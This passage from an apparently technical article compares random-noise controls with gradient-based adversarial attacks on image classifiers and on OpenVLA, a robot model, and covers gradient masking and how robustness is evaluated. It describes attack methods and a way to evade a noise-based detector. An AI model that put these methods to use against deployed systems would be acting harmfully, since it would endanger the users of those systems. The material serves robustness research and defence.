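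Extra draws help much less with large inputs. Near a flat boundary, the best of 10,000 draws typically moves about 3.7 times as far toward the boundary as an ordinary draw of the same length. By the √d law, the best draw must still be about 7.5 times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation on MNIST, and over 100 times as long on a 224 by 224 colour photograph. Random testing also misses rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

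### Measured comparisons

Szegedy and colleagues included a noise control in their 2013 paper. They trained networks A and B on one half of the MNIST training images and network C, which had the same design as A, on the other half. The table gives error rates on test images, with perturbation size measured as the root mean square change per pixel.

| Perturbation | Size | Network A | Network B | Network C |
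|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Computed for A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Computed for A, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Noise added less than one percentage point to the error rate at either size. The attack used neither network C's weights nor its training images, yet at size 0.1 the perturbations computed for A caused about 16 times as many errors on C as noise did, so the two networks share some of the harmful directions. In a separate test, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made digits hardly readable to people, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly.

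The contrast is just as clear in *ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), which attacks OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements of a robot arm. The attack uses projected gradient descent to push the model's internal representation of each camera image away from the original. It needs the weights of the image encoder but not those of the language model that chooses the movements. The table gives the share of simulated tasks that the robot failed, averaged over four sets of 500 trials.

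| L∞ limit | Uniform noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 24.25% | 39.15% |
| 4/255 | 25.15% | 90.70% |
| 8/255 | 23.93% | 100% |

The robot failed 23.5% of tasks without any perturbation, so the differences under noise are small enough to be due to chance. The control used uniform noise, which is weaker than random signs at the same bound, but this cannot explain why the attack caused more failures. Uniform noise at 8/255 has a larger L2 norm than any perturbation allowed at 4/255, yet the attack at 4/255 caused almost four times as many failures.

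### Networks that fail under noise too

The contrast can be much weaker for other kinds of model. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) tests WiSARD, a classifier that converts its inputs to bits and looks up the resulting patterns in memory tables. On network intrusion data, FGSM lowered its accuracy by an average of 35.9 percentage points, random L2 noise by 27.0 and random L∞ noise by 24.5. FGSM perturbations are also measured by the L∞ norm, so if the perturbation sizes match, random noise did about two thirds as much damage as FGSM under that norm.

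There are two likely reasons. Intrusion records have far fewer inputs than images, so a computed direction has less of an advantage. Lookup tables also have no useful derivatives, so FGSM may have followed a poor direction. Without the noise baseline, the 35.9-point drop would look like evidence that the attack had found an effective direction.

Large noise can disable networks that small noise does not affect. In *When Alignment Fails* (2025), a robot model failed 48% of tasks under Gaussian noise, 83% under speckle noise and 85% under salt-and-pepper noise. Speckle noise varies each pixel in proportion to its brightness, and salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. The paper suggests that abrupt local changes disrupt the model more than smoothly distributed ones. Testing this would require all three kinds of noise to be the same size, and the ranking could still depend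 on whether size is measured in L0, L2 or L∞.

Blur and weather effects change neighbouring pixels in a coordinated way, so they are not random directions. They still cause errors in large recent models. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports that a blur resembling frosted glass reduced the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, by 9.4%.

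### Two views of one error set

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in extremely rare "pockets" that exist near virtually every image but that random sampling almost never hits. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that no such pockets are necessary to explain adversarial examples. It considers the error set, which is all the inputs that a network misclassifies. Testing with noise measures how much of the noise around an image falls in this set, while an adversarial attack measures the distance from the image to the nearest point in the set.

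If the boundary of the error set is flat, one measurement determines the other. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel also has standard deviation σ along any fixed direction, including the one that leads straight to the boundary. A noisy image is an error if its movement in that direction exceeds the distance D to the boundary. The error rate μ is therefore Φ(−D/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Solving for D gives

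D = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

For an error rate of 1% on noisy images with σ = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is about 0.23 away from the original image. The number of inputs, d, does not affect this distance, but it determines the length of the noise, σ√d. On a 224 by 224 colour image, that length is 0.1 × 388, or about 39, so the nearest error is about 167 times closer to the original than the noisy images are. If the 0.23 were spread evenly over the image, each colour value would change by less than a sixth of a brightness step.

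To test the formula, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate for each test image, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. They did this for ordinary, noise-trained and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, and for ordinary and noise-trained networks on ImageNet. Most images lay close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were farther away than expected from its performance in noise.

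They also averaged many misclassified noisy versions of one CIFAR-10 image. Each was about 2.8 from the original, but their average was only 0.33 away and the network still misclassified it. Averaging cancels the sideways movements and keeps the movement towards the boundary, which the errors have in common. Projected gradient descent found an error at a distance of 0.12. Noise at σ = 0.05 had an error rate of about 1.7%, for which the formula predicts a distance of 0.11. This is good evidence that, at least for this image, noise and the attack were reaching the same region.

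### Where the link weakens

By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if noise causes errors at a rate μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ), whatever the shape of the error set. A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly, and the networks that Ford and colleagues tested came close to it. The inequality gives no such guarantee for the original image, where the link between error rate and distance depends on the boundary being roughly flat.

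The prediction can be inaccurate for individual images. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the formula predicted a distance of 0.246 to the nearest image labelled "miniature poodle", and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found an image with another wrong label at only 0.024. The error rate for one wrong class therefore gives little information about the distance to the others.

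The link between robustness to adversarial perturbations and robustness to random noise does not hold for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network. It resists L∞ perturbations better than an ordinary network, but under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 it classified 78.2% of images correctly, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary one. When random pixels were turned black or white, it classified 27.5% correctly, compared with 81.4%. The network appears to have learned to threshold each pixel, which removes small changes but makes its decision boundary far from flat.

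On CIFAR-10, adversarial training improved accuracy under noise and most kinds of blur, but it reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% under the most severe loss of contrast.

The way images are stored can also distort a noise experiment. When Ford and colleagues added severe Gaussian noise to ImageNet images in memory, an Inception v3 network trained on noise classified 57% of them correctly. It classified only 10% of the published versions of the same images correctly, because those had been compressed as JPEGs. Experimenters should therefore generate control noise in memory and pass the noisy images directly to the network.

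### Training on noise and adding it at test time

If adversarial examples and errors in random noise come from the same set, training on noisy images should also help against attacks. Ford and colleagues found that it did, but less than adversarial training. The formula suggests that this is because noise training still leaves errors close to many images. When noise with σ = 0.1 was added, a noise-trained CIFAR-10 network still had an error rate of at least 0.1% on about 40% of test images. If the decision boundary is flat, each of those images has an error within a distance of 0.31. For the nearest error to be 5 away, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵, even in much stronger noise with σ = 0.6.

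Networks do not come near such rates. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

Noise can also be part of the defence when the network is in use. Randomised smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and combines the answers. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) applies it to models that predict the paths of road users. Smoothing made prediction errors depend less on how large a change the attacker could make, usually with little loss of accuracy on unaltered data. Training on noise as well helped one model with both kinds of smoothing tested, but the other with only one.

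*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses noise to detect attacks on medical images. Slight Gaussian noise hardly changes the prediction for an ordinary image, but it almost always restores the original class of an image perturbed with FGSM. If the decision boundary were flat, random noise would push an adversarial example back across it at most half the time, so the boundary near these examples is probably strongly curved. An attacker who knows about the detector could average gradients over the noise to find perturbations that still work when noise is added.

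### Random starts

The random starting points of attacks such as projected gradient descent are a form of noise. Carlini and colleagues note that starting from a random point can reduce the distortion an attack needs by 10%, and that using at least 10 starting points has worked well.

When an attack starts from random noise, evaluating that starting point before the first gradient step gives a noise baseline with almost no extra computation. The attack on OpenVLA starts this way, and its control shows that the noise alone has no measurable effect on the robot, so the gradient steps must cause the harm.

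The Square Attack in AutoAttack also samples random changes, but it keeps only those that improve the attack's objective. Its final perturbation is therefore not random and cannot replace a noise control.

### Random search as a test of the attack

A noise baseline can also show that an attack is broken. If noise fools a network on images where a gradient attack of the same size fails, the attack has a bug or poor settings, or the network is masking its gradient.

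The earlier masking example multiplied the small model's logits by 100. Random points in the box still fool that model 8% of the time, so a few dozen draws would expose the masking.

Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image at the size being tested. For a more thorough search, they suggest using about a hundred images and a few hundred thousand samples. The search starts far from the original image and, after each success, accepts only smaller perturbations. Noise and the gradient attack should be compared on each image, because the gradient attack can have a higher average success rate and still fail on some images where noise succeeds.

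Searches more elaborate than plain noise can reveal smaller faults. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, developed a randomised attack that does not use gradient descent and has no step size to tune. Network accuracy under this attack was similar to or significantly lower than under PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, so those two attacks had overestimated the robustness of some networks. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* compares white-box attacks with SPSA, which estimates a gradient from the network's outputs at randomly perturbed inputs. The paper reports signs of masking in two published defences, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter.

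Ford and colleagues propose measuring a defended network's accuracy in Gaussian noise as an even simpler check. They tested several ImageNet defences that were already known to mask gradients, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none improved accuracy in noise. The check needs no attack, so masking cannot distort the result. However, Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network would fail it despite its real resistance to small L∞ changes, so a poor result justifies further investigation but does not prove masking.

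A defence that passes these tests may still be weak, because random search misses almost all adversarial examples close to a large image. The evidence for the defence in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) is stronger, because several different tests gave consistent results. Black-box attacks did worse than white-box ones, attacks with more steps did better, and 1,000 random restarts lowered accuracy only marginally.
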